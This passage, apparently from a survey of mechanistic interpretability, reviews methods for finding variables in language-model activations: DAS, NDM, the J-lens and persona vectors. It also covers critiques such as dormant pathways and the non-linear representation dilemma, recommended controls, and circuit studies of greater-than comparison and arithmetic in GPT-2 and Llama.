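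SAE features averaged lower than standard dimensions in 14 of the 16 combinations with results for both, the same in one, and one point higher in the other. With the same supervision, features from a general-purpose dictionary were no better than the vector's raw coordinates for isolating these variables. They may still be easier for a person to interpret, which this test doesn't measure.

On IOI, Mueller and colleagues looked for the repeated name and its position in the outputs of GPT-2 small's four S-inhibition heads. They scored each method by how closely the logit difference matched the program's prediction. For the position, the mean squared error was 1.93 with DAS and 2.26 when they swapped the outputs of whole heads. These are typical errors of about 1.4 and 1.5 logits, so the improvement from DAS was fairly small.

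#### Why the whole vector can score 100%

In the colour questions, the program first finds the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up the letter at that position. Suppose the base labels its four choices A, B, C and D, and the right answer is D. The source labels its choices P, Q, R and S, and the right answer is P, the first choice. If the exchange moves only the position, the model should output A, the first letter in the base's list. If it moves only the letter, the model should output P.

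In layers close to the output, the activation at the last token may contain little relevant information besides the chosen letter. Copying the whole vector from the source then produces P, which matches the program's prediction for the letter variable, so the IIA can be 100% even though the method has not separated the letter from anything else. Copying the same vector fails for the position variable, because the correct output would be A.

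The difference shows in the average over layers. When the two variables predict different outputs, exchanging the whole vector at one layer and token cannot be right for both, but DAS can choose different directions for each. The answer's position is one of the clearer successes in the benchmark, with a best IIA of 96% on Gemma and 93% on Llama, compared with 69% for the whole vector on both.

#### Why the carry is hard to find

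The carry results are much weaker. At the best layer, DAS reached 37% on Gemma, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance, and 66% on Llama, which they call only a faint sign of success.

The choice of pairs makes even the second figure less impressive. In half of the test pairs, the source changes the carry but keeps much else fixed. For example, with 17 + 75 as the base and 11 + 71 as the source, importing the carry of 0 should turn 92 into 82, which is also the source's own answer. Copying the entire sum would therefore pass the test, which may be why exchanging the whole vector reached 46% on Llama. Random pairs, such as 17 + 25 with 30 + 47, are a better test of whether the carry moves alone.

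Mueller and colleagues suggest that the difference between the models comes from how they split numbers into tokens. Llama treats a two-digit number as one token, whereas Gemma uses a separate token for each digit. They also raise the possibility that neither model has a carry variable, or that the models represent the carry in a non-linear form that exchanging directions would miss.

### What the user has to know in advance

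DAS automates the search for directions, but the user must supply a program precise enough to predict the output of every exchange. The carry program predicts a definite answer of 32, but "the model understands addition" is too vague to predict one. The user must also find pairs of inputs for which competing variables predict different outputs. If both colour questions used the letters A to D in the same order, importing the answer's position would always give the same result as importing its letter, so the user could not tell from any score which variable the subspace carries.

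As with circuits, the model must also be able to do the task, so Mueller and colleagues leave out any pair on which it makes an error. Someone still has to decide which layers and positions to try, although Boundless DAS and HyperDAS automate some of the other choices.

Wu and colleagues warn that failing to find a variable does not prove it is absent. The search may have settled on poor directions or been run in the wrong place, or the variable may have a non-linear form. The search also needs a program, which may be wrong or may omit quantities that the model uses but no one has thought to name.

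## Finding subspaces without naming a variable first

Some searches find candidate directions or subspaces without a program, using only the activations or two contrasting sets of prompts. Researchers then have no prediction of how exchanging a candidate should change the output, so they have to test separately whether it has any effect.

### Variance and mean differences

Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks directions by variance, but activations can vary a lot along a direction that later layers never use. Suppose a two-dimensional activation takes these values:

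| Subject | Style | Activation | Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | Formal | (10, 1) | +2 |
| Plural | Informal | (−10, 1) | +2 |
| Singular | Formal | (10, −1) | −2 |
| Singular | Informal | (−10, −1) | −2 |

The output is twice the second number. The first number accounts for 99% of the variance, so PCA ranks its direction first, but swapping it between any two prompts doesn't change the output.

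Comparing means works better here. The average activation is (0, 1) for plural subjects and (0, −1) for singular ones, and the difference, (0, 2), points along the direction that controls the output. This requires labelled prompts but no algorithm. But the two sets of prompts must not differ in other ways. If all the plural prompts were formal and all the singular ones informal, the difference would be (20, 2), which mostly reflects style.

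Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, measured a similar mismatch in GPT-2 small. At one point in the IOI circuit, the 32 highest-variance directions out of 768 accounted for 78% of the total variance. Patching them lowered the logit difference by only 0.22, or 4% of the summed effects of all the groups of directions. These 32 directions are also 4% of the 768, so their share of the effect was no larger than their share of the directions, despite their high variance.

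In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well mean differences separate activations on correct answers from those on incorrect ones in 11 models. The mean difference scored between 0.72 and 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features computed without labels scored only 0.51 to 0.62. But probes trained on one dataset scored 0.39 to 0.66 on others, so much of a direction's success can depend on the particular prompts used to find it.

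To test whether the direction matters causally, Cho and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to an activation:

new activation = activation + α × direction

Steering changed how often the models gave false answers, which is evidence that the direction affects the output.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues automated this kind of search for character traits in 2025. Their method, as described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from a plain-language description of a trait. It uses the description to produce two groups of activations, one with the trait and one without it, and subtracts one group's mean from the other's. The difference is called a persona vector.

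A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it, which could help correct unwanted changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's behaviour. Researchers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far an activation lies along its vector.

Later work applied the pipeline to the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. It produced ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension, and found that adding vectors together could control several traits at once. This supports using the vectors as controls, but it is weaker evidence that each vector isolates one trait, because the two groups may also differ in other ways.

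### Circles and curves

Some information takes more than one direction to represent. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. According to Huang and Hahn, the search Engels and colleagues used grouped sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. It then applied PCA to the reconstructions and plotted pairs of the leading components, where a circle would be visible.

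A circle needs two dimensions. With idealised values, four of the seven days would be:

| Day | Position on the circle |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

Tuesday and Sunday have the same first coordinate, so the first direction alone cannot distinguish them. Copying only the first coordinate from Thursday into Tuesday gives (−0.90, 0.78), which is outside the circle and matches no day. Copying both coordinates gives Thursday. A circle also makes some calculations simple, since moving forward two days is the same rotation from any starting day.

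Gurnee and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can represent the current position in a line of text as a point on a curve. If the curve runs through several dimensions, the vectors for neighbouring positions can be similar and those for distant positions different, without any vector being very long.

A method that returns single directions may split a circle or curve into several features, none of which reveals the overall shape. Steering also becomes less reliable because a straight path between two points can leave the curve. On a circle of the days of the week, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre and far from every day. Exchanging the whole subspace avoids this problem by moving the activation from one actual value to another.

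### Neighbor distance minimization

Huang and Hahn try to divide the whole activation space into subspaces of several dimensions, without labels or a hypothesised algorithm. Their method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), assumes that many features belong to groups in which only one feature can be active at a time. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot also be "a". Features in the same group can share dimensions without interfering, while groups that are often active together need separate dimensions.

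They first checked this assumption in a small network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions. After training, the two groups occupied orthogonal subspaces. The separation was weaker when each group was inactive 75% of the time, because the two groups were then rarely active together.

To find such subspaces, NDM measures how close each activation is to its nearest neighbour. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 0 or 10 depending on the previous word, and the second is 0 or 10 depending on the topic. With one prompt for each of the four combinations:

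- Splitting the space along the original axes gives every activation a neighbour at distance 0 in each part, because two prompts always share each value.
- Rotating the axes by 45° before splitting mixes the two variables. The average distance to the nearest neighbour is then 3.5 in each part.

NDM therefore learns a rotation R that minimises these distances:

loss = average over activations of the sum, over all subspaces, of the distance to the nearest neighbour in that subspace

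Smaller distances roughly mean that each subspace contains less varied information. Rotation cannot change how much information the whole space contains, so lowering the total information across the subspaces also reduces the information they share.

The number and size of the subspaces are not known in advance. For GPT-2 small, NDM starts with subspaces of 32 dimensions and trains R for a while. It then estimates the mutual information between each pair (how much one subspace reveals about the other) and merges pairs that share too much information for their size. Training and merging continue until no pair exceeds a threshold. Processing one layer of GPT-2 small takes about two hours on an H100 GPU.

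#### Tests against known circuits

Huang and Hahn chose places in the IOI and Greater-Than circuits where the model has gathered a piece of information but not yet used it. They patched each subspace in turn with its value from a counterfactual prompt and used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated the effects were. The coefficient is 0 when every subspace has the same effect and approaches 1 when one of many subspaces accounts for the whole effect.

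One large subspace could score well just by containing everything, and so could a small one with most of the variance. The coefficient was therefore also calculated with the effects divided once by each subspace's dimension and once by its variance. The table averages the three versions. The PCA column uses the better of two ways of grouping the components.

| Information | NDM | Groups of SAE features | PCA | Random directions |
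|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: previous token | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| IOI: subject's position, layer 6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| IOI: subject's position, layer 8 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| IOI: subject's name | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Greater-Than: starting year | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| **Average** | **0.71** | **0.56** | **0.38** | **0.21** |

They consider anything above 0.6 good. On the Greater-Than task, patching one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of valid years by 29.7 percentage points, and no other subspace lowered it by more than 5.4. That subspace held less than 4% of the variance. The two subspaces with the most variance together held 40%, but their effects were only 0.7 and 1.2 points.

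The average of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic, because Huang and Hahn chose the best of 24 settings using the same five tests. Across those settings, the average ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. The worst setting still beat PCA, but it did not beat the best result for groups of SAE features. Collecting the activations from a different set of texts lowered the best average to 0.61.

#### Interpreting the subspaces and larger models

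Huang and Hahn interpreted each subspace by looking for inputs with similar activations in it. In one layer of GPT-2 small, different subspaces held the previous token, the position in the text, the topic, and whether a token had been repeated. They found no clear meaning for two of the 11 subspaces in that layer, or for four of the 13 in a later layer.

Gemma 2 2B was the largest model in the experiments. For this model and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the prompts contained a false statement, such as that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by a question about his prize. The model can repeat the false statement or answer "Physics" from memory. Some subspaces affected only one of these two processes. In Qwen, for example, patching one subspace to disrupt recall raised the share of answers that repeated the false statement from about 60% to 100%. Patching the same subspace to disrupt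 use of the prompt had no such effect. No detailed circuit is known for this task, so the experiment doesn't establish what information each subspace carries.

NDM also separates information by statistical independence rather than causal role. A city's country largely determines its continent, so NDM might merge the two even if the model uses them separately. Its subspaces must be at right angles to each other. In GPT-2 small, each must have at least 32 dimensions, which may be too large for a variable with only a few values.

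### J-space

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the words a model could say. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, and repeated key experiments on two others. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds a direction for every token in the vocabulary:

1. **Measure the effects.** Run a thousand prompts. For a given layer, calculate how a small change to the residual stream at each position would change the final layer's vector there and at every later position. The matrix of these gradients is called a Jacobian.
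2. **Average them.** Average the matrices over positions and prompts to get one matrix, J, for the layer. This separates a general tendency to make the model say a word from an effect in one particular context.
3. **Find the directions.** For each token, take the row u of the model's output matrix that produces its logit, and calculate v = Jᵀu. Moving an activation along v makes the token more likely, now or later, on average.
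4. **Decompose an activation.** Approximate it as a sum of a few of these J-lens vectors with no negative weights. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25.

The J-space is the set of all vectors that such sums can produce. It isn't a subspace in the usual sense. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may together span the entire residual stream. The J-space is small because each sum can use only a limited number of them. It accounts for no more than 10% of the variance in the activations. In roughly the first third of the layers, little of the J-lens's output makes sense.

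#### Exchanging and removing concepts

To test whether these vectors affect the model's answers, Gurnee and colleagues swapped pairs of concepts. The prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" never mentions a spider, but "spider" appears in the J-lens at middle layers. Swapping "spider" with "ant" exchanges the amounts of the two vectors in the activation and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would become 0.5 and 3. This swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

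J-lens vectors are built from gradients of the output, so changing them should affect the output. In a stronger test, Gurnee and colleagues made concept vectors from mean activations, without the J-lens. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately. In one task, the model named an item it had chosen, such as a sport, and in the other it had to infer an unstated middle step.

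| What they swapped | Named the new item (in the top five tokens) | Gave the new answer (top token) |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only about 6–7% of the variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second, but produced most of the effect. Holding the J-space fixed nearly eliminated the remainder's effect, which suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-space in later layers.

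Some uses of a concept don't depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed its answers about the passage's language and about a famous author in that language, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. When the model had to wrap text at the right width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping number vectors had no effect. When it was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in its J-space, and the swap changed its answer. A search limited to the J-space would therefore miss the representation of line length that the model uses for wrapping.

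The swaps also fail often. In one experiment, swapping one country, month, animal or number for another produced the right change in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the swap's strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number words.

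In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to near zero. Translation and summarisation fell well below the level of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but sentiment classification and a standard multiple-choice knowledge test were almost unaffected. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This overstates the results. On mathematics problems, for example, the model did much better when it could write out its steps.

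#### What Gurnee and colleagues claim

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has several of the same functions: the model can report its contents, change them on request, and use them in many kinds of reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and don't claim that the model reproduces the full architecture the theory describes. One difference is that information in the brain's workspace circulates through recurrent loops, whereas in a transformer it passes through the layers in one direction.

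They also describe the J-lens as approximate and incomplete, partly because its basic form only covers concepts with single-token names. The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, but J-lens readouts for open models are available on Neuronpedia, so outside researchers can examine whether similar structure appears in other models.

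## Checking that a subspace is one the model uses

When an exchange changes a model's output as predicted, the new activation can produce that output, but the model may not work that way on ordinary prompts. The exchange can create an activation that the model never produces by itself, or the search can be flexible enough to fit any hypothesis. The subspace can also carry only part of the variable and still give the predicted answer on most inputs.

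### The dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a direction that passes the exchange test for the wrong reason. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, x, is +1 or −1 depending on the variable, but has no effect on later layers. The second, d, can affect the output but is 0 on every prompt. The source activation is (1, 0) and the base activation is (−1, 0).

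| Direction exchanged | New activation | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| x alone | (1, 0) | None, because later layers ignore x |
| d alone | (−1, 0) | None, because d is 0 in both runs |
| (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | d rises from 0 to 1 |

In the last row, the component along the diagonal is 0.71 for the source and −0.71 for the base. The patch adds the difference, 1.41, times the unit diagonal vector to the base, which gives (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1). Swapping the source and the base gives (0, −1), so the patch makes d follow the variable, which it never does in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues call d a dormant direction. DAS trains only on the output, so it would select the diagonal.

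An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron activations have no effect on its output. Any of these dimensions that varies with the variable can serve as x. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such directions in any MLP block between a component that writes a piece of information to the residual stream and one that reads it.

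Makelov and colleagues tested this on IOI, with the order of the two names as the variable. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass information about this order to the name movers in later layers, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for layer 8's MLP block. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in that block's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The test prompts used names, objects, places and a sentence template that were not in the training prompts.

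| What they exchanged | Logit difference removed | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block: learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP block: only the part that affects the block's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP block: all neurons | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part the name movers' queries can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
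| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The direction in the MLP block loses most of its effect without the part that the block's output ignores, and exchanging all the neurons slightly helps the model. This matches the two-coordinate example. The effect of the direction in the residual stream barely depends on the ignored part. This direction is also close to the one that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names, which Makelov and colleagues calculated separately. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

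In a further test, Makelov and colleagues ran the same inputs through an MLP block with random weights, learned a direction in its activations, and added the resulting change to the real block's output. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had. The random block had learned nothing about names, so the effect must come from the block's place in the network.

The same pattern appeared in factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Exchanging the activation along one direction in an MLP block could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but exchanging the whole block's activations had a negligible effect. The one-direction exchange is nearly equivalent to a small edit of the block's weights, which may explain why Hase and colleagues had earlier found that researchers can edit a fact successfully in layers that don't seem to store it.

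Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream. Everything earlier layers contribute at a token position must pass through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP block.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the evidence and to the word "illusion". They argue that an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 4% means that DAS found nothing in the MLP block. The share of the logit difference removed can be large even when the model's answer doesn't change. For example, an exchange that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the remaining probability on the other name, removes about half of the logit difference but leaves the answer the same.

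They also criticise the factual recall experiment for learning and testing each direction on the same single pair of facts. A direction that always produces the source's answer would pass this test, regardless of what the model does with other facts.

Wu and colleagues' third argument is that the test for an illusion also rejects good directions. They use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper, which turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, replacing the third unit's base value with its source value gives the right output, 5. Wu and colleagues then keep only the part of that unit's direction that affects the output, (0, 0.4, 0.2), and get 1.8, which is 20% of the full change.

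That figure depends on the length of the vector. An exchange needs a direction of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. After rescaling, the exchange gives 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the gap larger, but it removes the gap. However, the misleading direction in this network, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes the rescaled test, because the output is a single number and depends on only one direction. We therefore can't tell from this toy network whether the test works.

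The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. They still disagree about how to describe the MLP result. In the two-coordinate example, one can say that d is unused. One can equally say that both diagonal directions carry the variable and that their effects on d cancel unless an exchange changes only one of them. Wu and colleagues treat this kind of cancellation as a real property of the network. Makelov and colleagues concede that the second description is possible but find it implausible that nearly every MLP block along the way would contain two strong signals that cancel.

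The random-weights result supports Makelov and colleagues, since it makes these directions look like a by-product of linear algebra. But anyone who relied on IIA would have rejected their IOI direction, as the reply points out. Even a 100-dimensional subspace of the MLP block reached an IIA of only 13%. These experiments show that dormant pathways exist in language models, but they don't show that such a pathway can reach a high IIA on new prompts.

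### When a flexible map fits any algorithm

DAS rotates an activation before exchanging part of it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible function can take the place of the rotation. They proved that, under five assumptions, one can then match any network perfectly to any algorithm for the task it performs:

1. **Countable inputs.** One could list all possible inputs, as one can for strings of text.
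2. **No lost information.** Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
3. **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. **Compatible order.** The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. **Competence.** The network solves the task.

Such a function can exist because an exchange can create combinations that no real input produces. The exchange converts both activations, combines part of the source with the rest of the base, and converts the result back. If no real input produces that combination, the function can turn it into any activation, including one that leads to the predicted output. The function can then carry out the algorithm itself, and the network only has to turn activations into answers.

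The second and third assumptions are idealised. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights if rounding is ignored, and they accept that the third can fail in theory. The proof also doesn't establish whether the function can be learned from a limited number of examples, so they tested this with reversible neural networks.

Sutter and colleagues first repeated the equality experiment from the original DAS paper. With linear maps, the IIA for the equality variables dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also scored above 80% on a network with random weights. One algorithm, which only stores the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which they attribute to the limited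 capacity of their map.

For IOI, they used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a program with one variable, the order of the names. Only the 160-million and 410-million models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached perfect IIA at every model size when the weights were random. The maps could also align the program with the trained 31-million and 70-million models, though less accurately. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

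These maps generalised to new prompts of the same kind, but they failed when the training and test prompts shared no names. At least part of what they had learned was therefore specific to the names.

Restricting the map to a rotation makes a low score possible again, so a high one means more. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect IIA only at the end of training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy. But the restriction has three limits:

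- It assumes that the model stores the variable in a linear subspace, and a good linear score doesn't prove that this holds in general.
- A linear map can still learn some of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues sometimes found a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy.
- It gives no protection against dormant pathways, which need only an exchange along one direction.

They call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled rule for how complex the map may be. Researchers who train probes have argued about the same question for years without settling it.

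### Activations the model would not normally produce

The dormant-pathway exchange works by creating an activation, (0, 1), that no prompt produces. Other exchanges can also do this. Suppose a model's activations for one class fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exchanging coordinates between enough pairs of activations will produce an activation outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

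They also measured the effect in language models for steering along a mean difference, reconstruction with a sparse autoencoder, and exchanges with Boundless DAS. In all three cases, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

Some of these departures don't matter. If the change lies entirely in directions that the next layer's matrix maps to zero, the matrix's output stays the same. A change can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a number and the exchange changes its size but not its sign. But whether a departure matters depends on the claim, because an exchange that has no effect on the final answer could still mislead someone about what happens in an intermediate layer.

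Harm is more likely when the new activation turns on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small example network with three hidden units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network predicts class A if the units' total is above zero and class B otherwise. They add the difference between the two class means to the class B activations to turn them into class A activations.

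| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first kind, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second kind, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both changes give the intended answer, but in the first the answer depends entirely on unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would count the first change as a success. In an extended version of the network, the same change is harmless in some contexts but makes the network output a third class in others, so a limited set of test prompts can miss the problem.

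As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of DAS. For each exchange, they average natural activations in which the program's variables have the values that the exchange is supposed to produce. The penalty grows with the distance between the altered activation and this average:

total loss = ε × distance from natural activations + error on the predicted output

In the two-coordinate example, the target would be (1, 0). The misleading exchange gives (0, 1), which is 1.41 away. Exchanging x alone gives the target exactly but doesn't change the output. No single direction achieves both aims, so with a large enough ε the search would correctly fail.

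Grant and colleagues tried the penalty on the price experiment from the Boundless DAS paper. Small values of ε brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering the IIA. On an artificial dataset, they trained with only a modified penalty, which applies only to the subspaces for the named variables. The distance from natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions worked better on classes left out of training.

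The result is promising, but the improvement on new classes was shown only on artificial data. The penalty applies equally to harmless and harmful departures, and a smaller departure can still activate a unit that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues don't have a general method for telling the two kinds apart.

### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that a hypothesis is roughly right everywhere, or exactly right on some inputs and wrong on others. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to tell:

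1. **Keep the correct inputs.** Leave out those on which the model itself makes a mistake.
2. **Find a candidate subspace,** with DAS or another method.
3. **Group the inputs.** Draw a graph with one node per input, and join two inputs if exchanges between them give the predicted output in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined.
4. **Predict the group.** Train a classifier to tell which group a new input belongs to, and examine the features it uses.

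They illustrated this with a model the size of GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to compute (A and B) or C from three statements that are each true half the time. They started with a deliberately crude program whose only variable was the final answer. At one position in the middle of the network, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of about 78%.

In the group where the hypothesis worked, "A and B" was almost always false, so the answer was the same as C. The subspace seems to carry C and not the final answer. Suppose the source has A and B true and C false, while the base has all three false. The source's answer is true, so the program predicts "true" after the exchange, but copying C alone leaves the answer false. If the pairs are random, a subspace that carried only C would make this kind of error 19% of the time and score 81%, close to what Li and colleagues observed.

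The remaining inputs, where "A and B" is true, formed a group that also had high IIA within itself. That result is less informative, because the answer for these inputs is always true. The failures were in exchanges between the groups, which suggested adding "A and B" to the program as a variable. DAS then found a nearly perfect subspace for "A and B", as well as an earlier, imperfect one. Grouping the inputs again pointed to A as the next missing variable.

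The fourth step matters because choosing inputs on which exchanges succeed guarantees a high score on those inputs. The classifiers in this example could predict the groups for new inputs, both from the truth of the three statements and from sparse-autoencoder features, so the distinction between the groups was not an accident of the sample. But the true formula was known and had only three parts, so the example doesn't show how easily someone could interpret the groups in a less tidy task.

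### Controls and what they rule out

No single control covers all these problems. The most useful ones each deal with a different alternative explanation:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Exchange random subspaces of the same size | Any exchange of that size would have the effect |
| Repeat the search on an untrained model | The search learns the task instead of finding it in the model |
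| Test on new wordings and new names | The subspace fits particular words or sentence patterns |
| Measure a leakage baseline | The predicted answer appears even without the learned subspace |
| Look for a double dissociation | The subspace affects everything, not just its own variable |
| Test transfer to a related task | The subspace fits only the task used to train it |
| Remove the part that later layers ignore | The effect depends on a dormant pathway |

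Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, use several of these controls to study how models distinguish, for example, a cup's real colour from its colour in a painting. They compared steering a model along a direction with steering it along 20 random directions of the same length, because single random directions had proved unreliable as a comparison. They also tuned the steering strength for each random direction in the same way as for the real one, since otherwise only the real direction would benefit from tuning.

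Their leakage baseline measures how often a cruder exchange gives the predicted answer, and they count only the learned subspace's improvement over that baseline. The same correction would reduce DAS's best score for the carry in Llama to 20 points, which is its gain over exchanging the whole vector.

Steele and colleagues wrote four sentence patterns for each kind of context to separate the variable from the wording. They also varied which context came first independently of which one the question was about, so that a subspace for "first" or "second" could not be mistaken for one for "painting" or "reality". A subspace that acts through a dormant pathway can still have an effect on new wordings. For example, Makelov and colleagues' direction in the MLP block removed 46.7% of the logit difference on a template that was not used to find it.

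A double dissociation requires two subspaces. Exchanging the first should change one output but not the other, and exchanging the second should do the reverse. One subspace alone is weaker evidence, because the output that didn't change might be harder to change. Steele and colleagues looked for this pattern between the colour a model reports and the colour it uses in a further inference, and between the real colour and the painted one. They describe the second dissociation as only partial, so they base their causal claim on control by the learned subspace and on transfer. To test transfer, they trained a subspace on one kind of context, such as beliefs, and exchanged it in prompts about others, such as the past.

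## What the searches found about arithmetic, recall and planning

Researchers have traced arithmetic more often than almost any other behaviour, because the answer can be a single token and every input can be varied systematically. Several groups have explained how models add, and some of them studied the same models, so their accounts can be compared.

### Greater-Than in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) gave the first detailed account of how a language model performs a numerical task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. They traced by hand the Greater-Than circuit that ACDC later partly recovered. Each prompt gives the year an event began, such as a war in 1741, and leaves GPT-2 small to complete the last two digits of the year it ended. On average, the model gives valid endings (those above 41 in this example) 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

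Using path patching with the 1701 counterfactual described earlier, they found two stages:

1. **Copying the year.** Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend from the last position to "41" and copy it there. Taken alone, their output raises the logit of "41" itself.
2. **Comparing.** The MLP blocks in the last four layers turn this into a preference for later years. Two of them raise the logits of all years above 41. The last block mostly favours the next 50 years or so, and the earliest works mainly through the other three.

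The model needs several neurons to make the comparison. Each neuron affects the logits in a fixed pattern, which its activation can strengthen, weaken or reverse, but the correct cutoff moves with the starting year. The combined effects of the ten most important neurons in one MLP block give a rough cutoff, and including more neurons makes it sharper.

The circuit passed tests of both faithfulness and necessity. It kept 89.5% of the model's probability difference when everything outside it received the 1701 prompt. When Hanna and colleagues instead gave the 1701 prompt to the circuit and the normal prompt to everything else, the difference fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on invalid years than on valid ones.

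GPT-2's greater-than circuit also works on some other prompts. It recovered 88.9% of the model's performance on a sentence about a range of prices, but only 67.8% on a rising list of years, where the model also used another MLP block and two more attention heads. The circuit is also active on "The war ended in the year 1741 and started in the year 17", where it makes GPT-2 predict a later year even though the correct year is earlier. The circuit responds to a type of sentence that usually calls for a larger number, so it isn't a general mechanism for comparing numbers.

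The vectors entering the MLP blocks were neatly ordered by starting year, but removing the dimensions that showed this order hardly changed the output. This result was a warning for later work on number representations. Draye and colleagues note that Merullo and colleagues have since replicated the Greater-Than mechanism with cross-layer transcoders.

### Addition as a collection of narrow rules

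In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied all four basic operations in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, an open 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. They patched every head and MLP block at every position. As in Greater-Than, a few heads copy the numbers to the last position and later MLP blocks produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, a probe could read the answer with high accuracy only at the last position, from layer 16 onward.

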